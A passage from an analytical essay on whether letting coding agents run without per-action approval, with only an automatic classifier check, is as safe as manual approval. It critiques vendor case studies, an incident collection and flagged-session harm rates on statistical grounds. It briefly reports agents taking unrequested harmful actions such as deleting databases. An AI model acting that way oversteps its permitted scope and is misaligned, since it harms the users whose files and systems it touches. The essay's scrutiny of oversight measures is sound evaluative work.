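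An automatic check ran before each action. People didn't have to approve every command, and the outcome was still good. But at least the first agent apparently had credentials that would have let it do enormous damage, so its permissions weren't narrow either. Anthropic chose these examples to promote the feature, and it doesn't list any harmful actions that the classifier let through.

Some of Anthropic's customers work without approving each action. The vehicle company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight, and its engineers review finished pull requests in the morning. They still review the code but no longer approve most actions individually. Anthropic reports that companies using automatic mode produce about 25% more pull requests per user, but gives no figures on defects in those pull requests. These examples show that a serious engineering team can work this way, but they don't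 show that the work is as safe. Nuro's example also involves research agents, whose mistakes may do less harm than mistakes in a login service.

### Why single cases cannot give rates

An incident report proves that a failure is possible and often shows how it happened. It can't show how common the failure is, because that requires knowing how many times people did the same thing without a problem, and people don't write incident reports about those cases.

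Even a large collection of incidents has this problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases, or 28% of the collection, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31, the prompts were too uninformative to be useful (some cases had both problems). The 28% figure may be weaker evidence against switching off the prompts than it seems.

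But a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without prompts. If the same share applied to the agents in the collection, sessions without prompts would account for barely more than their share of incidents. The true share for those agents is unknown, so we can't tell from the 28% whether the prompts prevented any incidents.

Incident reports are also skewed toward sudden, visible damage. A deleted database is more newsworthy than a missing permission check, which may go unnoticed. Companies are also more likely to publish incidents they prevented than incidents they caused.

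Anthropic's comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026 comes closer to giving a rate. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automatic ones, perhaps because the automatic ones are longer. If 6 of the flagged manual sessions and 7 of the flagged automatic ones are harmful, the shares are 6% and 2.3%, even though automatic mode has one more harmful session overall. Users also choose the mode themselves, so the two groups may do different work. Anthropic could compare the modes much better by publishing harmful actions per million sessions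 in each, ideally from a trial that assigns the mode at random.
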